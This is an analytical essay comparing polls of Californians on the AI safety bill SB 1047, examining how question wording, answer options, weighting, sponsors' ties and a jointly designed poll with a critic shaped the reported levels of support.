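AIPI's July question first described the bill as requiring companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and making them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". Respondents next read the supporters' argument that powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They then read the opponents' argument that the bill would harm innovation, create needless red tape, push companies out of California, and hit small and open-source developers hardest.

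Two of those objections, that companies would leave and that small developers would suffer, were also central to the Chamber's question. When respondents read them alongside the case for the bill, supporters still outnumbered opponents by about three to one. This suggests that the Chamber's result depended heavily on leaving that case out, though the question's references to fines and bureaucrats may also have mattered.

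AIPI's description was also incomplete. It omitted the $100 million threshold, so respondents read that small developers might suffer most without learning that the bill covered only very expensive models. That probably reduced support for the bill. But the main question helped the bill by leaving out the new state office and the fines, and by wrongly giving the impression that developers would be liable only after a catastrophe.

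The margins of error in the table are not directly comparable, because the Chamber's makes no allowance for weighting, which usually makes a sample less precise. AIPI's July poll and the Chamber's were almost the same size, but the Chamber reported a margin of ±3.09 points and AIPI reported ±5.2, which is as wide as that of a simple random sample of about 355 people. AIPI had weighted its answers by education, gender, race, survey engagement and 2020 vote, so the Chamber's smaller margin does not necessarily mean its poll was more precise. YouGov's method, which Economic Security Project Action published with the results, multiplies the ordinary margin by √(1 + *CV*²), where *CV* measures how unequal the weights are. YouGov's weights had a *CV* of 0.37, which widened its margin by about 7%.

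### The closest comparison

AIPI's second poll ended on 5 August and the Chamber's began on 9 August. Both came before the mid-August amendments, so the text of the bill was the same. AIPI found 65% support and 25% opposition, while the Chamber found 28% support and 46% opposition. The 37-point gap in support has a margin of error of about 5.8 points (√(4.9² + 3.09²)), so chance can't explain it.

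The AI Policy Institute's press release did not include the question behind the 65% figure. The wording was probably close to that of the July question, since the survey repeated the same arguments about cyberattacks, biological weapons and harm to innovation.

The polls differed in other ways as well:

- **Answer options.** The Chamber offered "neutral", which 26% chose, while AIPI's July question offered "not sure". But even if every neutral respondent in the Chamber's poll had supported the bill, support would have reached only 54%, still 11 points below AIPI's figure.
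- **Voter screen.** Bold Decision interviewed likely voters, and AIPI described its respondents only as California voters. This probably mattered little, because both September polls of likely voters in California found majorities for the bill.
- **Panel.** AIPI recruited through online panels. The source of Bold Decision's online respondents is unknown, so the effect of this difference is hard to judge.
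- **Earlier questions.** The Chamber's respondents had just read that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs. In AIPI's July survey the question about the bill came first.

Most of the 37 points therefore seem to come from what respondents read, including the jobs claim as well as the question itself. The exact share is unknown. To measure it, a pollster would have to randomly assign the two descriptions to people in the same sample, and nobody seems to have done this for SB 1047. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a 2025 study of opinion on Colorado's AI law that used control groups, but that study examined how discussion changes people's answers rather than how a description does.

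The Binder survey and the Chamber's poll were both one-sided, but the Chamber's moved opinion more. The Binder survey's favourable description produced 7 to 18 points more support than AIPI's three summer polls, while the Chamber's description produced 31 to 42 points less. One likely reason is that AIPI's respondents knew the bill was about safety, so leaving out the opposing arguments, as the Binder survey did, changed support less than leaving out the bill's purpose, as the Chamber did.

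### The new agency

The Chamber's question opened with the new state agency. AIPI asked about the same agency in July, but described it as a Frontier Model Division that would "oversee developer compliance with AI safety requirements". Given that description, 53% supported it, 13% opposed it and 34% were unsure. In early August, shortly before the amendments, 56% wanted to keep the division in the bill and 16% wanted to remove it.

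AIPI's description wasn't neutral either, since it gave the agency an attractive purpose. But the July survey suggests why opponents would emphasise the agency. Of the eight provisions AIPI listed, the agency had the lowest support and the highest opposition. By comparison, 74% supported requiring safety measures and 5% opposed it.

### The case against AIPI's polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is open about wanting to influence the debate. Its July press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, says the field lacks an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI will fill that role. It describes AIPI's core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI. This mission gives AIPI a reason to choose questions that will show such concerns.

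AIPI also had ties to the bill's supporters. It had worked with Encode Justice, which later co-sponsored SB 1047, to poll Californians on an earlier Wiener bill, according to AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped release the July results in its *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

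The July question also presented uneven arguments. Supporters warned of specific dangers, while opponents complained about red tape and accused the other side of "fear mongering", which may have put some respondents off. The question left out better arguments against the bill, such as the argument that the state should regulate risky uses of AI instead of large models, which was close to Newsom's reason for the veto.

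AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, overstated the early August results when he called them an "undeniable public mandate" for the version of the bill without technology companies' changes. In that poll, a modest majority of 55% agreed that the bill was good policy and should not be moderated.

According to The Guardian, opponents dismissed the favourable polls because groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted them. Those groups' involvement is a good reason to check the questions, but it doesn't by itself show that the answers were wrong. The university poll is harder to dismiss on these grounds because political scientists ran it as part of a wider election survey, and a centre at California State University, Long Beach sponsored it. Hetrick describes the bill as requiring developers of advanced AI to adopt safety measures but does not print the poll question, so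 the question may have been one-sided as well.

### The poll AIPI wrote with an opponent

After criticism of the earlier polls, Colson and Dean Ball together developed the questions and wording for a new one. Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who supported AI development and was sceptical of regulating it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, called the poll an "adversarial collaboration", meaning research that people on opposite sides design jointly. The account of how Colson and Ball worked comes from AIPI, whose press release doesn't quote Ball.

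Ball opposed SB 1047 as a whole, which gave him a reason to object to wording that favoured it. He was not against every part of the bill, and after the veto he suggested splitting it up and considering audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements separately.

Their first question gave the bill's full name and listed its main requirements, including safety protocols and audits. It also mentioned, in neutral language, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. The opponents' argument came first this time, and said the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. The supporters' argument was much the same as in July.

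The result was 62% in support and 25% opposed. Support was within the margin of error of AIPI's early August poll, but 8 points below the 70% AIPI found later that month. AIPI's own wording may therefore have raised support by a few points, but it can't have produced the whole majority, since most respondents still supported the bill after reading a question that one of the bill's critics had helped write.

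One weakness of the question was that it left out the warning about companies leaving California. A later question came closer to the Chamber's message and included arguments from both sides. Critics, including Nancy Pelosi and many AI startups, argued that burdensome regulation could stifle innovation and hurt smaller companies. Supporters, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that the bill would protect public safety and keep California at the forefront of innovation. On this question, the supporters' lead narrowed to 48% to 33%.

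This result is hard to interpret because seeing Pelosi among the critics and Musk among the supporters may have influenced people as much as the arguments did. Among Democrats, 68% had supported the bill in the first question, but only 50% sided with its supporters here. The share of Republicans fell much less, from 53% to 47%.

AIPI and Ball also asked who should regulate AI. Forty-seven percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% thought only the federal government should act. In the Chamber's poll, 51% had preferred a federal approach and 25% a state one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because someone could prefer a national law but still want California to act if Congress did nothing.

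### How firm the support was

The size of the majority depended partly on how easily respondents could avoid taking a side. In four polls of Californians (AIPI's July and early August polls, the one with Ball, and the university survey), support ranged from about 57% to 65%, but its lead over opposition stayed between 37 and 42 points. The share who neither supported nor opposed the bill varied much more, from roughly 10% to 28%.

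Many people were also less sure about what politicians should do than about the bill itself. In July, 59% supported it, but only 47% thought their state legislators should vote for it, while 15% wanted a vote against and 38% were unsure. 52% wanted Newsom to sign the bill, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Nearly half said a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their own vote.

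YouGov's national poll didn't measure this kind of uncertainty because respondents could only say that Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no option for people who didn't know. In that poll, 80% chose signing. Support in AIPI's July poll was almost the same, 79%, when unsure respondents are left out. The headline that 80% of voters wanted Newsom to sign therefore partly reflected the answer options.

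So much uncertainty helps explain why a short description could change the result. AIPI's July survey did not measure how many respondents had heard of SB 1047, but many were probably forming an opinion from the few sentences they were given. This problem affects the favourable polls as well as the Chamber's.

### Californians' views in 2025

A later survey didn't ask about SB 1047, but it gives some idea of what Californians think about AI safety when nobody is campaigning for or against a particular bill. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) questioned 1,601 adults in June and July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. It came from Carnegie California, part of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

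In that survey, 53% strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and only 3% strongly disagreed. Californians also wanted the government to require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and provide detailed plans to prevent harm, two of the main ideas in SB 1047. Protection for whistleblowers at technology companies had 79% support. These answers are much more consistent with the polls that found majority support for the bill than with the Chamber's poll, which found 28% support.

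These results fit AIPI's choice of arguments less well. Only 38% listed the use of AI to build or acquire chemical, biological or radiological weapons among their biggest worries, compared with 72% for privacy and 65% for spam or fraud. The Chamber's optimism about jobs also had little public support. Klaus and colleagues found that half of Californians expected AI to worsen their local job market within three years.
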